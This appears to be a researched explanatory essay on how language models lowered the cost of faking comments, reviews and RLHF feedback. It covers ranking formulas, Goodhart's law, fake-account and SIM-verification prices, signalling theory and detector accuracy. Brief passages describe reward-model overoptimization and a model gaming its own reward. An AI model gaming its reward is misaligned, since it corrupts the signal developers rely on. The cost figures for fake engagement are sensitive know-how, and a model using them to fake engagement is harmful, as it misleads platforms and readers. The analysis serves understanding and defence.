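# How generative AI lowered the cost of faking human engagement and feedback

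## What engagement and feedback signals are, and who relies on them

An engagement signal is a recorded action, such as a view, like, comment or reply, that an online platform treats as a sign of interest. Platforms use these signals to rank posts, videos and products. Companies that build AI systems collect a similar signal, human feedback, by having people rate or compare a model's answers, and then train their chatbots on the results. Both platforms and AI companies assume that a person produced each signal and spent some effort on it. That assumption became less reliable once language models, the text-generating programs behind ChatGPT (released in late 2022) and its rivals, could write a relevant comment, a plausible review or a reasoned judgment of which of two answers is better within seconds.

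Suppose a recruiter argues on LinkedIn that companies should stop giving applicants take-home tests. The post gets forty thoughtful comments, each several sentences long, with specific objections and stories from the writers' own jobs. LinkedIn's ranking software detects an unusually strong response and shows the post to more people. A reader scrolling by infers that forty professionals found the argument worth their time, and perhaps that the recruiter is worth following. An AI developer who gathers text from the web gets a sample of how informed people argue and, if some comments have more likes than others, a free record of which replies people prefer.

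If software wrote the forty comments, all three have drawn the wrong conclusion. In *LinkedIn cracks down on AI-generated comments*, Hutchinson (2026) reported in November that LinkedIn now flags suspected AI comments as less valuable, which moves them down the default "most relevant" order without removing them. LinkedIn's product chief said that views of such comments fell by more than 20% in testing, which still leaves most of those views in place. Hutchinson also argues that chatbots are more likely to cite platforms that vet their users in some way, which he says explains Reddit's prominence in chatbot answers. People who never open a social network can therefore still depend on its comments through chatbots.

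### From actions to a ranking

A recommender is a system that chooses and orders what each user sees, using predicted or observed engagement. For each post it might show, a model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely this particular user is to click, like, comment or share. The recommender multiplies each estimate by a weight that the platform has chosen, adds up the results and sorts the posts by the total:

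score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment) + …

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes this weighted sum as the typical core of a ranking system, often with hundreds of further terms and adjustments. The paper came out of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, so it is about as close to an inside account as is publicly available.

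Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a comment has a weight of 10, and the model estimates that a user has a 5% chance of liking the recruiter's post and a 1% chance of commenting on it. The post's score is 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. If the forty comments then lead the model to raise its estimate for commenting to 3%, the score more than doubles to 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35, even though the post has no more likes than before.

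*Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025), an audit of Reddit's r/popular feed, found that recent comments and recent votes were strong predictors of a post's rise. Even comments that the audit classed as undesired slightly slowed a post's fall. A system that counts comments without much regard to their merit would behave this way, although an outside audit can only infer the ranking formula from how posts move.

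Platforms rank by engagement because doing so keeps people on the site. When Facebook and Instagram moved some users to roughly chronological feeds in 2020, those users spent an average of 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over three months, according to evidence Cunningham and colleagues collected. The platforms' ordinary feeds also use other factors, such as quality scores and surveys, so ranking by engagement may not account for the whole difference. Engagement is still the main factor, according to *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025).

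Workshop participants reported that high-effort actions predicted whether users would keep coming back better than low-effort ones did. A long comment was a better predictor than a short one, and a repost with text was better than a bare repost. A platform that acts on this will give extra weight to signals that used to take thought and that language models have made easy to fake.

### From human comparisons to a chatbot

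After its initial training on web text, a language model only continues whatever text it receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. One large model at this stage names George W. Bush, then continues with other politicians, an internet gambling law and calendar trivia. A model with further training names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

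Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is part of that further training. Lambert describes it in three steps. Developers start with a model that can follow a user's questions. They collect human preferences between answers and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers as those people would. Then the chatbot produces new answers, the reward model scores each one, and the developers adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely.

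*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version at the AI company Anthropic. Annotators (people paid to write, label or compare examples) held open-ended conversations with a model. At each turn they saw two possible replies and picked the more helpful and honest one. In a separate task they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. The researchers mostly let the annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, so the standard became whatever the annotators valued or took the trouble to notice. About once a week, the researchers used fresh comparisons to train new versions of the models.

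The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a number *r* and ties the numbers to choices:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two options with equal scores have an even chance of being chosen, and a lead of 2 points gives the higher-scoring option a chance of about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The calculation doesn't account for how each choice was made, so a careful judgement, a random click and a verdict copied from another chatbot all count equally unless somebody filters the data beforehand.

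RLHF is now one part of this later training. Lambert lists it alongside instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer in the expected form, and a newer method that rewards answers a computer can verify. Human preferences now matter most where a computer can't verify the answer, in tone, style and the many small judgements about what makes an answer good.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Comments and reward scores are proxy signals, which are measurable things used in place of what one cares about. The platform counts comments as a proxy for something like enjoyment, and the AI developer computes a reward score as a proxy for helpfulness. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control things.

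*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. In the regressional kind, the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so picking the highest proxy values also selects for high noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. The extremal kind occurs when selection pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Forty comments may well mean that a post is interesting, but ten thousand may mean that people are fighting. In the causal kind, someone acts on the proxy in a way that breaks its link to the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) explains that if informative answers happen to be long, a reward model may learn to favour length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better.

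None of these three requires anyone to cheat. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained a chatbot against one while checking it with the other. The two reward models agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used for training scored the chatbot higher than the other did, although both had learned from the same kind of honest data. Social feeds have a similar problem. A study of 715 users of X (formerly Twitter), described in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), found that the algorithmic feed was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with users' own values than posts that matched them. People reply to posts that annoy them, and the recommender uses those replies as a signal to show them more.

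The adversarial Goodhart effect occurs when a proxy fails because other parties manipulate it for their own ends. (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses the term for a different problem, a model that games its own reward.) Manheim and Garrabrant write the platform's measure as M = G + X, where G is the goal and X is everything else that moves the measure. For comments, G is real interest and X is any other source of comments. A seller who knows that the platform sorts by M raises X on the posts that carry his advertisement. His advertisements may have no connection with popularity across the whole site, but they become common among the posts the platform selects. He needs no access to the ranking system, because the platform's own sorting promotes those posts.

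Manheim and Garrabrant treat incentives as a further case, the cobra effect, named after a possibly apocryphal story in which the authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred them. In this case, the manipulator finds a cause of the measure that was absent or constant when the regulator chose the measure, and increases it. Machine-written comments fit this description fairly well, because hardly any software could write a long, relevant comment when platforms learned that such comments correlated with interested readers.

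The manipulator in these models acts after seeing which measure the regulator uses, so disclosing the measure can help the manipulator. When Twitter published its ranking formula in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* noted the risk that people would use the details to game the system. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reports that X went further in August 2026, releasing its model configuration and core ranking details. Secrecy would provide only limited protection, because anyone can guess that comments affect ranking.

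When a proxy is protected from manipulation, it is often because faking it is expensive. A costly signal is informative because faking it costs more than the faker would gain. The recruiter's forty comments once had some of this protection, because faking them meant paying people to read the post and think of forty different things to say. That was rarely worth it for a little extra reach.

### Faked signals, induced engagement and AI-assisted feedback

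Complaints about "AI engagement" run together three things that do different damage.

A faked signal is one presented as a person's own reaction when no person had that reaction. For example, software produces a faked signal when it comments "Such an important point about take-home tests" under the recruiter's post on behalf of an account holder who never opened the post. In July, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button* that LinkedIn says it blocks hundreds of thousands of automated comment attempts a day. That number gives some idea of the demand, but the company gave no figure for how many attempts succeed.

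Induced engagement means real people's reactions to machine-generated content or comments. If a chatbot wrote the recruiter's post and forty people answered it in earnest, their interest is real, and a recommender that counts it as real is correct. Such content is common. 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* reports that up to 41% of the longer writing users see on LinkedIn, and about a third on X, is likely fully AI-generated. The data come from people who installed a browser extension from Pangram, a company that detects AI writing, and those people may not browse like everyone else.

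AI-assisted feedback comes from a real person who had a model write or decide part of it. For example, a Polish engineer who disagrees with a post might jot down three rough lines and ask a chatbot to improve the English, but the opinion is still hers. LinkedIn's product chief told users in July that many people refine their thoughts with AI and that this isn't always bad. Entrepreneur's *LinkedIn Is Fighting Back Against AI Slop* describes how the company tries to suppress generic machine text while sparing useful posts that had AI help. An annotator who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better and then adjusts its verdict also gives AI-assisted feedback, but one who submits the verdict unread is faking it.

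Engagement is genuine if a person had the reaction, and a detector of machine-written text can't determine that. It may flag the engineer's polished comment along with the automated one. It will pass all forty earnest human replies to the chatbot's post, and it can't assess a like or a star rating, which contains no text. Genuine and fake engagement can also appear in the same thread, as when an automated comment draws an angry reply from a person.

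### Faking before 2023

People faked engagement long before language models could help. Click farms paid workers, often with many phones each, to view and like posts and follow accounts. Spammers pasted the same comment, or a template with a few words swapped, under thousands of posts. Sellers paid people or refunded their purchases in return for five-star reviews. Annotators in a hurry could choose answers at random when asked to compare options.

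Each method had a weakness. Likes and follows took no thought, so click farms could sell them in bulk, but they carried little information even when genuine. Copied comments were cheap, but a filter could match the duplicates. Paid reviewers could write something specific to the product, but each review took a person's time.

Others used copied material to attract real reactions instead of faking them. Facebook found in 2019 that administrators outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for Black, Christian and Native American audiences. Cunningham and colleagues report that their main tactic was to repost content that had already drawn high engagement elsewhere. This resembles induced engagement, except that people made the material. Posts of this kind also reached large audiences. Among the 20 most-viewed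 posts that Facebook listed in its public releases over 2021 and 2022, between 60% and 80% failed basic quality checks for things like anonymous accounts, unoriginal content and spammy networks of pages.

So it was already cheap to attract real audiences with copied posts and to buy likes. Varied, relevant text was expensive to produce in quantity, because someone had to read each post or try each product and then write about it.

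## What one faked signal costs

Faking a comment involves more than writing it. Someone has to obtain an account to post it from, and the platform will find and delete some of the comments. A short formula combines these costs:

C = (A/n + H + T) / r

C is the cost of one faked signal that survives. A is the price of an account and n is the number of actions it performs before the platform removes it, so A/n is the account cost per action. H is the cost of human labour per action, T is the cost of machine-generated text, and r is the share of faked signals that survive. Dividing by r spreads the cost of the failures over the survivors. If a faker spends 5 cents on each of 100 comments and the platform deletes 20, the $5 total works out to 6.25 cents for each of the 80 that remain.

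The formula omits the seller's profit and the work of choosing which posts to target. Musser (2023) points out in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* that for some operations, writing may cost less than maintaining the accounts.

### A comment before and after language models

Few figures exist for what people earn by writing fake comments. Musser collected some from news reports and job adverts about Russian influence operations between 2014 and 2022. Writers earned $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and produced 5 to 25 posts an hour. Musser sampled at random from both ranges and got an average of about $0.44 a post.

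Text from a language model costs far less. Musser assumes a comment is about 40 tokens long, tokens being the word fragments AI companies bill by. In 2023 the most expensive commercial model in Musser's comparison cost $0.00006 a token, or $0.0024 a comment. An older model from the same company cost a thirtieth of that.

The other numbers can come from *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026). In autumn 2025, a fake Facebook account cost 8.6 euro cents, and 79% of the engagement the researchers bought on Facebook was still there after four weeks. Across all platforms, they traced about 99,000 purchased actions to 30,011 accounts, or roughly 3.3 actions per account. The table counts a euro as a dollar for simplicity and gives all amounts in cents. Its last column is for a person who checks the model's comments before posting them, assuming that checking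 is five times as fast as writing and that half of the comments are usable.

| | Person writes | Model writes, nobody checks | Model writes, person checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account (A/n) | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Human labour (H) | 44 | 0 | 17.6 |
| Machine text (T) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Total before removals | 46.6 | 2.8 | 20.7 |
| Cost per surviving comment (C) | 59 | 3.6 | 26 |

When a model replaces paid writers, the cost of a surviving comment falls about sixteenfold, and the account makes up over 90% of the remaining cost. Forty short comments under the recruiter's post cost about $1.40 with a model, compared with about $23 with paid writers.

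How far the cost fell depends heavily on the wage. Musser's average mixes people who ran Twitter accounts with people who wrote comments, who cost less. One Russian operation in 2022 paid $1.41 to $2.78 an hour and expected 20 to 25 comments an hour, or 6 to 14 cents a comment. If labour was 10 cents a comment, a surviving comment used to cost about 16 cents, and the cost has fallen a little over fourfold.

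The account's share of the cost falls the longer the account lasts. An 8.6-cent account costs more than the text it posts until it has posted about 36 comments. The accounts in the 2025 purchase had probably each performed many more than 3.3 actions overall, because Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found the same accounts promoting cryptocurrency scams, shops and politicians. On Instagram, where an account cost less than one cent, the account and the text would cost about the same even at 3.3 actions per account.

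Generative AI may not eliminate the labour. If a person still reads every comment before it goes out, that person accounts for most of the cost. In 2023 Musser expected most influence campaigns, except those that only wanted to distract people, to keep a human reviewer for quality and consistency. Someone who fakes comments to move a post up a feed may care even less about quality, since the ranking software mostly counts comments. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues also built a system in which a model wrote posts and software published them on all seven platforms they studied, with no human intervention after the initial set-up. The posts went on the researchers' own accounts, and the test didn't measure whether readers would find them convincing.

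### What researchers could buy in 2025

The figures for Facebook come from experiments by the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga. Since 2019 its researchers have bought fake engagement in six rounds to see how the platforms respond. They buy it for their own posts, so unlike most researchers who study fake accounts, they don't have to guess which engagement is fake.

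For the round from September to November 2025, the researchers registered 28 accounts on seven platforms and published 126 posts on harmless, non-political subjects. They then ordered followers, likes, views, shares and comments from ten sellers. They tracked the engagement for four weeks and checked after five weeks whether the accounts behind it still existed.

| Platform | Price of a fake account (euro cents) | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Fake engagement remaining after four weeks |
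|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 0.8 | 22% | 84% |
| X | 1.3 | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% | 56% |
| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% | 68% or 83% |
| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% | 79% |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% | 100% |
| VKontakte | 71.5 | 96% | 70% |

On average, the platforms had removed 50.4% of the fake accounts, up from 13% in 2024. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk, 2024), the report on the 2024 round, put that year's figure at 15%. The 50.4% is an unweighted average of the seven platforms' rates, so the Russian network VKontakte, which went from removing 2% of fake accounts to removing 96%, counts as much as Facebook. The other six platforms averaged about 43% in 2025, which is still a large improvement, although TikTok removed only 4% and contributed almost nothing to it.

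Deleting an account often leaves its fake engagement behind. VKontakte removed nearly all the accounts but left 70% of the likes, comments and other engagement that the researchers had bought. Bluesky removed more than half of the accounts and none of the engagement. In the formula, deleting an account lowers n, which makes each of its actions more expensive, but only deleting the engagement lowers r. X removed the largest share of the engagement, but this raised the cost only modestly. When 43% of fakes survive, each survivor costs 2.3 times as much as it would if all the fakes survived.

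X was the most expensive platform for a standard basket of 100 likes, 100 comments, 1,000 views and 100 followers. But views on X got cheaper, and €10 bought 156,000 of them. Any steps X took to make fake accounts harder to use didn't raise the price of views.

The total cost and the number of comments reported for this experiment may be wrong. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues report that the main purchase cost €252 and delivered 17,553 comments, 37,814 likes, 16,025 shares and 27,653 views, but their summary gives €252 as the price of a separate test with advertisements. The listed costs of that test add up to about €252, with €130 for the adverts and €121 for comments on them, so the figure for the main purchase may be a copying mistake. The two purchases also included almost the same number of comments, 17,553 and 17,442, so some comments may appear in both counts.

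The other is TikTok's remaining activity, which is 83% in the text and 68% in the table. The text groups TikTok with the weaker platforms, which fits 83% better, because at 68% TikTok would have done better than Facebook and VKontakte. Either number is an improvement on 2024, when nearly 100% remained.

### Have comments become cheaper?

The price of comments appears to have fallen as language models spread, as we would expect if models had replaced paid writers. *Social Media Manipulation 2022/2023* (Fredheim, Bay and colleagues, 2023) reports that in the 2022 round of the same series, €10 bought about 200 comments, or 5 cents each. In the 2025 advertising test, €121 bought 17,442 comments, or 0.7 cents each, about a seventh of the 2022 price.

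The two purchases are too different to support that conclusion. The 2022 price is an average for a typical post. In 2025 the researchers bought comments on advertisements on five platforms. After three days, Instagram had received 340% of the comments ordered, X about 25%, YouTube 21%, Facebook less than 1% and TikTok none. If the orders were the same size on each platform, nearly nine in ten of the delivered comments were on Instagram, and most of those were extras that the researchers hadn't paid for. The price per comment ordered would be quite different. There is also no evidence that a model wrote any of the comments.

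The main purchases don't give a reliable price comparison either. The researchers paid €168 in 2022 and €58 in 2024 for purchases that included 1,225 and 1,150 comments. But each purchase also included thousands of likes, shares and views, in different proportions, and the 2024 purchase used a partly different group of sellers, of which the American and British ones were the cheapest.

Fake comments were already cheap before ChatGPT. For *An analysis of fake social media engagement services*, Nevado-Catalán, Pastrana and colleagues (2023) collected daily price lists from 58 resale sites between March and August 2020. The median price of 1,000 comments was $25 on Instagram and $42 on YouTube, or 2.5 and 4.2 cents each. Even the worst-paid writer in Musser's data would have cost more than that, although people supposedly had to write the comments at the time.

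The likely explanation is that most of these comments required no new writing. Sellers offered both "custom" comments and "random" ones, which were generic remarks that fit under any post. Nevado-Catalán and colleagues state at one point that custom comments cost several times as much as random ones. Their later analysis found no clear difference in average price between comments advertised as custom and the rest, though custom ones more often reached very high prices. Nobody in the study bought any comments, so it is also possible that the labels were partly marketing.

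Models may have improved fake comments far more than they cut their price, and the price series would not show it. A comment that cost 3 cents in 2020 was probably a compliment that could sit under any post, while one at the same price today can refer to the recruiter's second paragraph and add an invented anecdote. Musser makes a related point about propaganda, that comparing costs alone leaves out the greater value of varied text, which is harder to detect than copied text.

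Recent retail prices don't show a collapse either. Surfshark's *Fake engagement* (2026), a price survey by a privacy software company, found in August that 1,000 "random positive" comments cost from $93 on YouTube to $287 on Facebook. Likes cost about $10 to $25 per 1,000 and views $1.40 to $6.70. The survey covered only two sellers, and all their prices were high by the standards of the 2020 resale sites, so the absolute prices can't be compared.

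The price of a comment relative to a like is a fairer measure, because a seller's general mark-up cancels out. On Instagram, a comment cost about 17 times as much as a like in 2020 and between 4 and 10 times as much in 2026. On YouTube, the ratio was about 5 in 2020 and between 4 and 9 in 2026. Comments may therefore have become cheaper relative to likes on Instagram, but there was no clear change on YouTube.

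### What sets the price of an account

When a model writes the text and no one checks it, the largest remaining cost is the account. Account prices mostly fell between 2022 and 2024, and the price of an account on X dropped by more than three quarters. In 2025 prices rose on every platform that had an earlier figure to compare with, and they rose most on VKontakte.

Some of that rise may come from a change in method. In 2024 the researchers recorded the lowest price they could find from wholesalers, but in 2025 they recorded the average across three markets, which is nearly always higher than the minimum. Over the same period, the lowest price for the phone verification that most new accounts need rose for YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, fell for VKontakte and X, and stayed the same for TikTok.

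To register an account, a user normally has to give a phone number and enter a code that the platform sends by text message. Sellers keep thousands of SIM cards and virtual numbers and charge a small fee to receive each code. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) introduced an index that tracks these fees daily for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

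The researchers identified 17 sellers, ranked them by web traffic and focused on the ten largest. They compute the index from four of these at a time, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, although COTSI's *Methodology*, the index's documentation, lists five. Software collects each seller's prices and the number of verifications in stock for every combination of country and platform. The published price is an average weighted by stock, so a very cheap offer has little effect if few verifications are in stock at that price.

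Over the year to July 2025, a verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, compared with $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules, which both make it harder for sellers to buy the cards in bulk. Elsewhere, a SIM costs little per verification because the seller can use the same card on hundreds of platforms.

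In the worked example, a machine-written comment from an account with a Japanese phone number would cost about $1.90, over three times as much as a paid writer's comment from an ordinary account. Fakers can usually avoid that price by registering accounts in another country, so a high price in one country does little to protect that country. Jon Roozenbeek, a co-author of the study, notes that someone can register a Facebook account in Russia and post about American elections without most readers noticing.

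The exceptions are WhatsApp and Telegram, where other users can see an account's phone number and a foreign one looks out of place. A verification averages $1.02 for WhatsApp and $0.89 for Telegram, against $0.10 for X and Instagram and $0.11 for LinkedIn. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram. The researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram. They read the rise as a sign of demand from influence operations, which is plausible, but the data don't identify the buyers.

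A cheap verification can also fail. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large seller's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. A buyer using the first seller pays nearly five times the list price for each working account. Much of the difference comes from virtual numbers, which platforms can often recognise and block, while a number on a physical SIM looks like any other customer's.

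These fees don't closely match the account prices from Riga. An Instagram account cost 0.8 euro cents there, less than a tenth of the average fee for an Instagram verification. Account sellers can presumably register accounts wherever verification is cheapest, and some of the accounts may not last long.

### What made each signal costly

Engagement signals differ in what, if anything, protected them from faking before language models, and so in how much the models changed.

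Faking views and likes cost almost nothing even without language models. *A black market for upvotes and likes* (2018) reproduces a job advert that offered 100 workers $0.15 each to like something on Facebook, at a total cost of $16.50 with fees. In 2020 the resale sites in Nevado-Catalán and colleagues' data charged a median of $4.32 for 1,000 Facebook likes, or less than half a cent each. The hired workers' likes cost nearly forty times as much, although the advert required workers to have 50 Facebook friends. Views can cost even less to fake than likes, because some music services count plays without requiring an account, which reduces A to zero. Language models had no cost to remove here, so they don't explain inflated like counts.

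The effort of writing made comments, replies and reviews harder to fake, apart from generic praise. In 2024 Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk still described comments as labour-intensive and found them several times more expensive than likes and views. Comments were also the most expensive item in Surfshark's survey, nearly four years after ChatGPT appeared. Sellers may be keeping the savings from using AI to write the text. Accounts that comment publicly may also get caught more often than accounts that only view, which would keep comments more expensive even if the text were free.

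Writing the text was never the whole cost of a fake review. In 2020 a Google business review cost between $1.40 and $18, and the upper price was hundreds of times that of an Instagram comment. Nevado-Catalán and colleagues attributed the high price of reviews to human labour and asked how AI-generated text would affect it. But they found that most review sellers required the customer to supply the text. Those customers were paying for someone to post it from an account that would pass as a real reviewer's, and a model that writes the text can't give the account that credibility.

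Other signals depend on a scarce resource, such as a phone number, a purchase, a verified identity or an account's history. A better language model doesn't produce more of these. A review that carries proof of purchase costs at least the price of the product, unless the seller refunds it. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues left VKontakte out of their advertising test because of its government-run identity checks for advertisers. On the other platforms, they could still buy accounts ready to run adverts, though these cost more than ordinary accounts, with the widest gap on YouTube.

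Accounts with a history are also for sale, at a much higher price than blank ones. Beluri, Stivala and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts*, found 38,253 accounts on offer across 11 marketplaces between February and June 2024. The median asking price was $157, more than a thousand times what a new Facebook account cost in Riga. Buyers are often paying for an existing audience as well as for the account's age, and asking prices may be higher than what anyone pays. Still, someone who paid the median price would have to post about 360 comments before the account's cost per comment fell to the 44 cents of Musser's average writer. Each comment would also risk the loss of the account.

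## How a signal loses its meaning when it becomes cheap

Readers can infer less from comments when fakes become cheap, because the old price kept most fakes away. The standard explanation comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), which describes a market where employers pay educated workers more even though their education taught them nothing useful for the job. Employers can't see in advance who will be productive, but they can see who has an education. If productive people find education easier to get, employers can still use it to identify them.

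### The signalling condition

In Spence's example, an unproductive worker is worth 1 to the employer and a productive worker 2. A unit of education costs the unproductive worker 1 and the productive worker 0.5, counting time and effort as well as money. If the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else, meeting the requirement raises a worker's pay by 1. The productive worker gets the education because it costs her only 0.75, but the unproductive worker doesn't because it would cost him 1.5. The employer gets the workers he expected, so he has no reason to change the rule.

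Any requirement between 1 and 2 units works. In general, a signal separates genuine senders from fakers when

cost to a genuine sender < benefit of sending < cost to a faker

Now suppose a machine halves the unproductive worker's cost. He can meet the requirement for 0.75, so he does, and the employer overpays him. Raising the requirement doesn't help, because any requirement high enough to deter him (more than 2 units) also deters the productive worker.

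The same thing can happen to comments. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a comment on the recruiter's post brings its sender attention worth 20 cents, and that a reader who already has an opinion spends 10 cents' worth of effort writing it down. In the earlier worked example, a faker who had to pay a writer spent 59 cents per surviving comment, so faking lost money. With a model he spends 3.6 cents, less than the genuine reader, so any benefit large enough to attract her will also attract him. Requiring longer comments makes this worse, because the extra length takes her more time but adds almost nothing to his cost.

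The separation was imperfect even before generative AI. With the lowest-paid writers in the same example, a fake comment cost about 16 cents, so faking would already have been profitable. Genuine comments won't disappear, because some people comment for pleasure, whatever the benefit.

A signal can also remain in use after it stops being informative. Spence showed that a market can settle into a state where everyone meets a requirement that gives no information about them, because anyone who skipped it would look worse. Cover letters could end up like this, with employers learning little from them but still rejecting applicants who don't send one.

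### What a reader can infer

Bayes' rule gives the reader's side of the problem. In terms of odds, it is

odds that a comment is genuine = (number of genuine comments ÷ number of fakes) × (how often genuine comments look like this one ÷ how often fakes do)

If fakes look just like genuine comments, the second bracket equals 1 and the odds depend only on how many comments of each kind there are. When 5% of comments are fake, the odds that any one is genuine are 19 to 1, so the reader can be 95% confident in it. At that rate, two of the recruiter's forty comments would be fake. If half were fake, that number would rise to twenty and the reader could be only 50% confident in any one comment.

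If the number of genuine comments stayed the same, fakes would have to increase nineteenfold to go from 5% to 50% of all comments. An increase that large is plausible. If the cost of each fake fell sixteenfold and a faker kept his budget constant, the share of fakes would rise from 5% to about 46%.

Readers could once also use a comment's specificity to judge whether it was genuine. Suppose 40% of genuine comments raise a specific point about the post, while only 2% of older fakes did. Genuine comments were then 20 times as likely as fakes to be specific, so even if half of all comments were fake, a reader could be 95% confident that a specific one was genuine. If a model makes 80% of fakes specific, genuine comments are only half as likely as fakes to be specific. With the same share of fakes, the chance that a specific comment is genuine falls to 33%, making it weaker evidence of a real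 person than a generic comment.

### How much a detector restores

Software that detects machine-written text can recover some of this confidence. Its value depends on what share of fakes it flags, what share of genuine comments it flags by mistake, and how common fakes are. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), a mathematical account of AI-text detection, gives the example of a detector that flags 95% of AI-generated essays and 5% of human ones. If 100 of 10,000 essays are AI-generated, it flags 95 of them along with 495 human essays, so only about 16% of its flags are correct. That figure rises to 95% if half the essays are AI-generated.

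The table shows the results of using that detector on 1,000 comments, assuming the platform deletes every comment the detector flags. It also shows the results for a weaker detector that catches 70% of fakes and wrongly flags 20% of genuine comments. The weaker detector's rates are invented.

| | 5% of comments fake | 50% of comments fake |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine share with no detector | 95% | 50% |
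| **Stronger detector:** genuine share after deletion | 99.7% | 95% |
| Flags that are correct | 50% | 95% |
| Genuine comments deleted | 48 | 25 |
| **Weaker detector:** genuine share after deletion | 98% | 73% |
| Flags that are correct | 16% | 78% |
| Genuine comments deleted | 190 | 100 |

When half of the comments are fake, the stronger detector lets readers be 95% confident again that a remaining comment is genuine, but it also deletes one genuine comment in twenty. When fakes are rare, it adds little confidence, and half of the comments it deletes are genuine. This is a reason to move suspected comments down the page, as LinkedIn does, rather than delete them.

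Results for comments may be closer to those of the weaker detector, because comments are short. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) shows that a cut-off set to flag 1% of 200-token human passages can flag a far larger share of 20-token ones, because the scores of short human texts vary more. The comments in the earlier cost example were about 40 tokens long. The paper proposes that detectors return "not enough text" when a passage is too short to judge, which would limit false alarms but leave many comments unclassified. It also cites a comparison of 13 detectors whose false-alarm rates ranged from 0% to 100%, and earlier evidence that detectors wrongly flag writing by non-native speakers.

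Detectors do much better on longer texts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low false-alarm rates for two commercial detectors when they label a whole essay "AI". One detector's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and less confident verdicts. The researchers couldn't measure how many AI-written essays the detectors missed, because nobody knew which applicants had used AI. Platforms can't measure how many AI-written comments a detector misses for the same reason.

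Combining detectors may help. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran two detectors on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022, so nearly every flag was a mistake. The detectors flagged 5,278 pages in common, close to the 5,422 expected by chance, so their mistakes were essentially unrelated. If two detectors each wrongly flag 5% of genuine comments and their mistakes are unrelated, both will wrongly flag the same comment only 0.25% of the time. When 5% of comments are fake, requiring both detectors to agree would raise the share of correct flags from 50% to about 95% and still catch at least 90% of the fakes. But the result may not hold for comments, which are usually much shorter than web pages.

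All of these calculations also count AI-assisted comments, such as the Polish engineer's, as fakes.

### Cover letters before and after ChatGPT

No one has measured the whole process for comments. The closest study is *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025), which examines cover letters on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short letter. It uses the site's internal records of 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs, with budgets of $30 to $250, from January 2021 to July 2024. In April 2023 the site added a tool that writes the letter at the click of a button, and the records identify which applicants used it.

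These applicants were real people who wanted the work, so their letters weren't strictly faked signals. But a machine-written letter gives a false impression of the effort that employers seem to have valued.

Galdin and Silbert measured effort as the time between an applicant first opening a job post and submitting an application. Before ChatGPT, this time averaged 1.47 minutes, although about 40% of applications from then had no usable time measurement. To measure tailoring, they had a language model grade each letter on nine questions, such as whether the applicant had clearly read the details of the post. Letters that were almost copies of the applicant's other letters got no credit for tailoring. On a small subset, the model's grades were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' grades were to each other.

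Before ChatGPT, a letter that scored one standard deviation higher on this scale improved an applicant's chances as much as cutting their price by $25.67, a large effect for a minute or two of work. In applications from late March 2024 onwards, the same improvement was equivalent to a price cut of $14.85, a fall of 42%.

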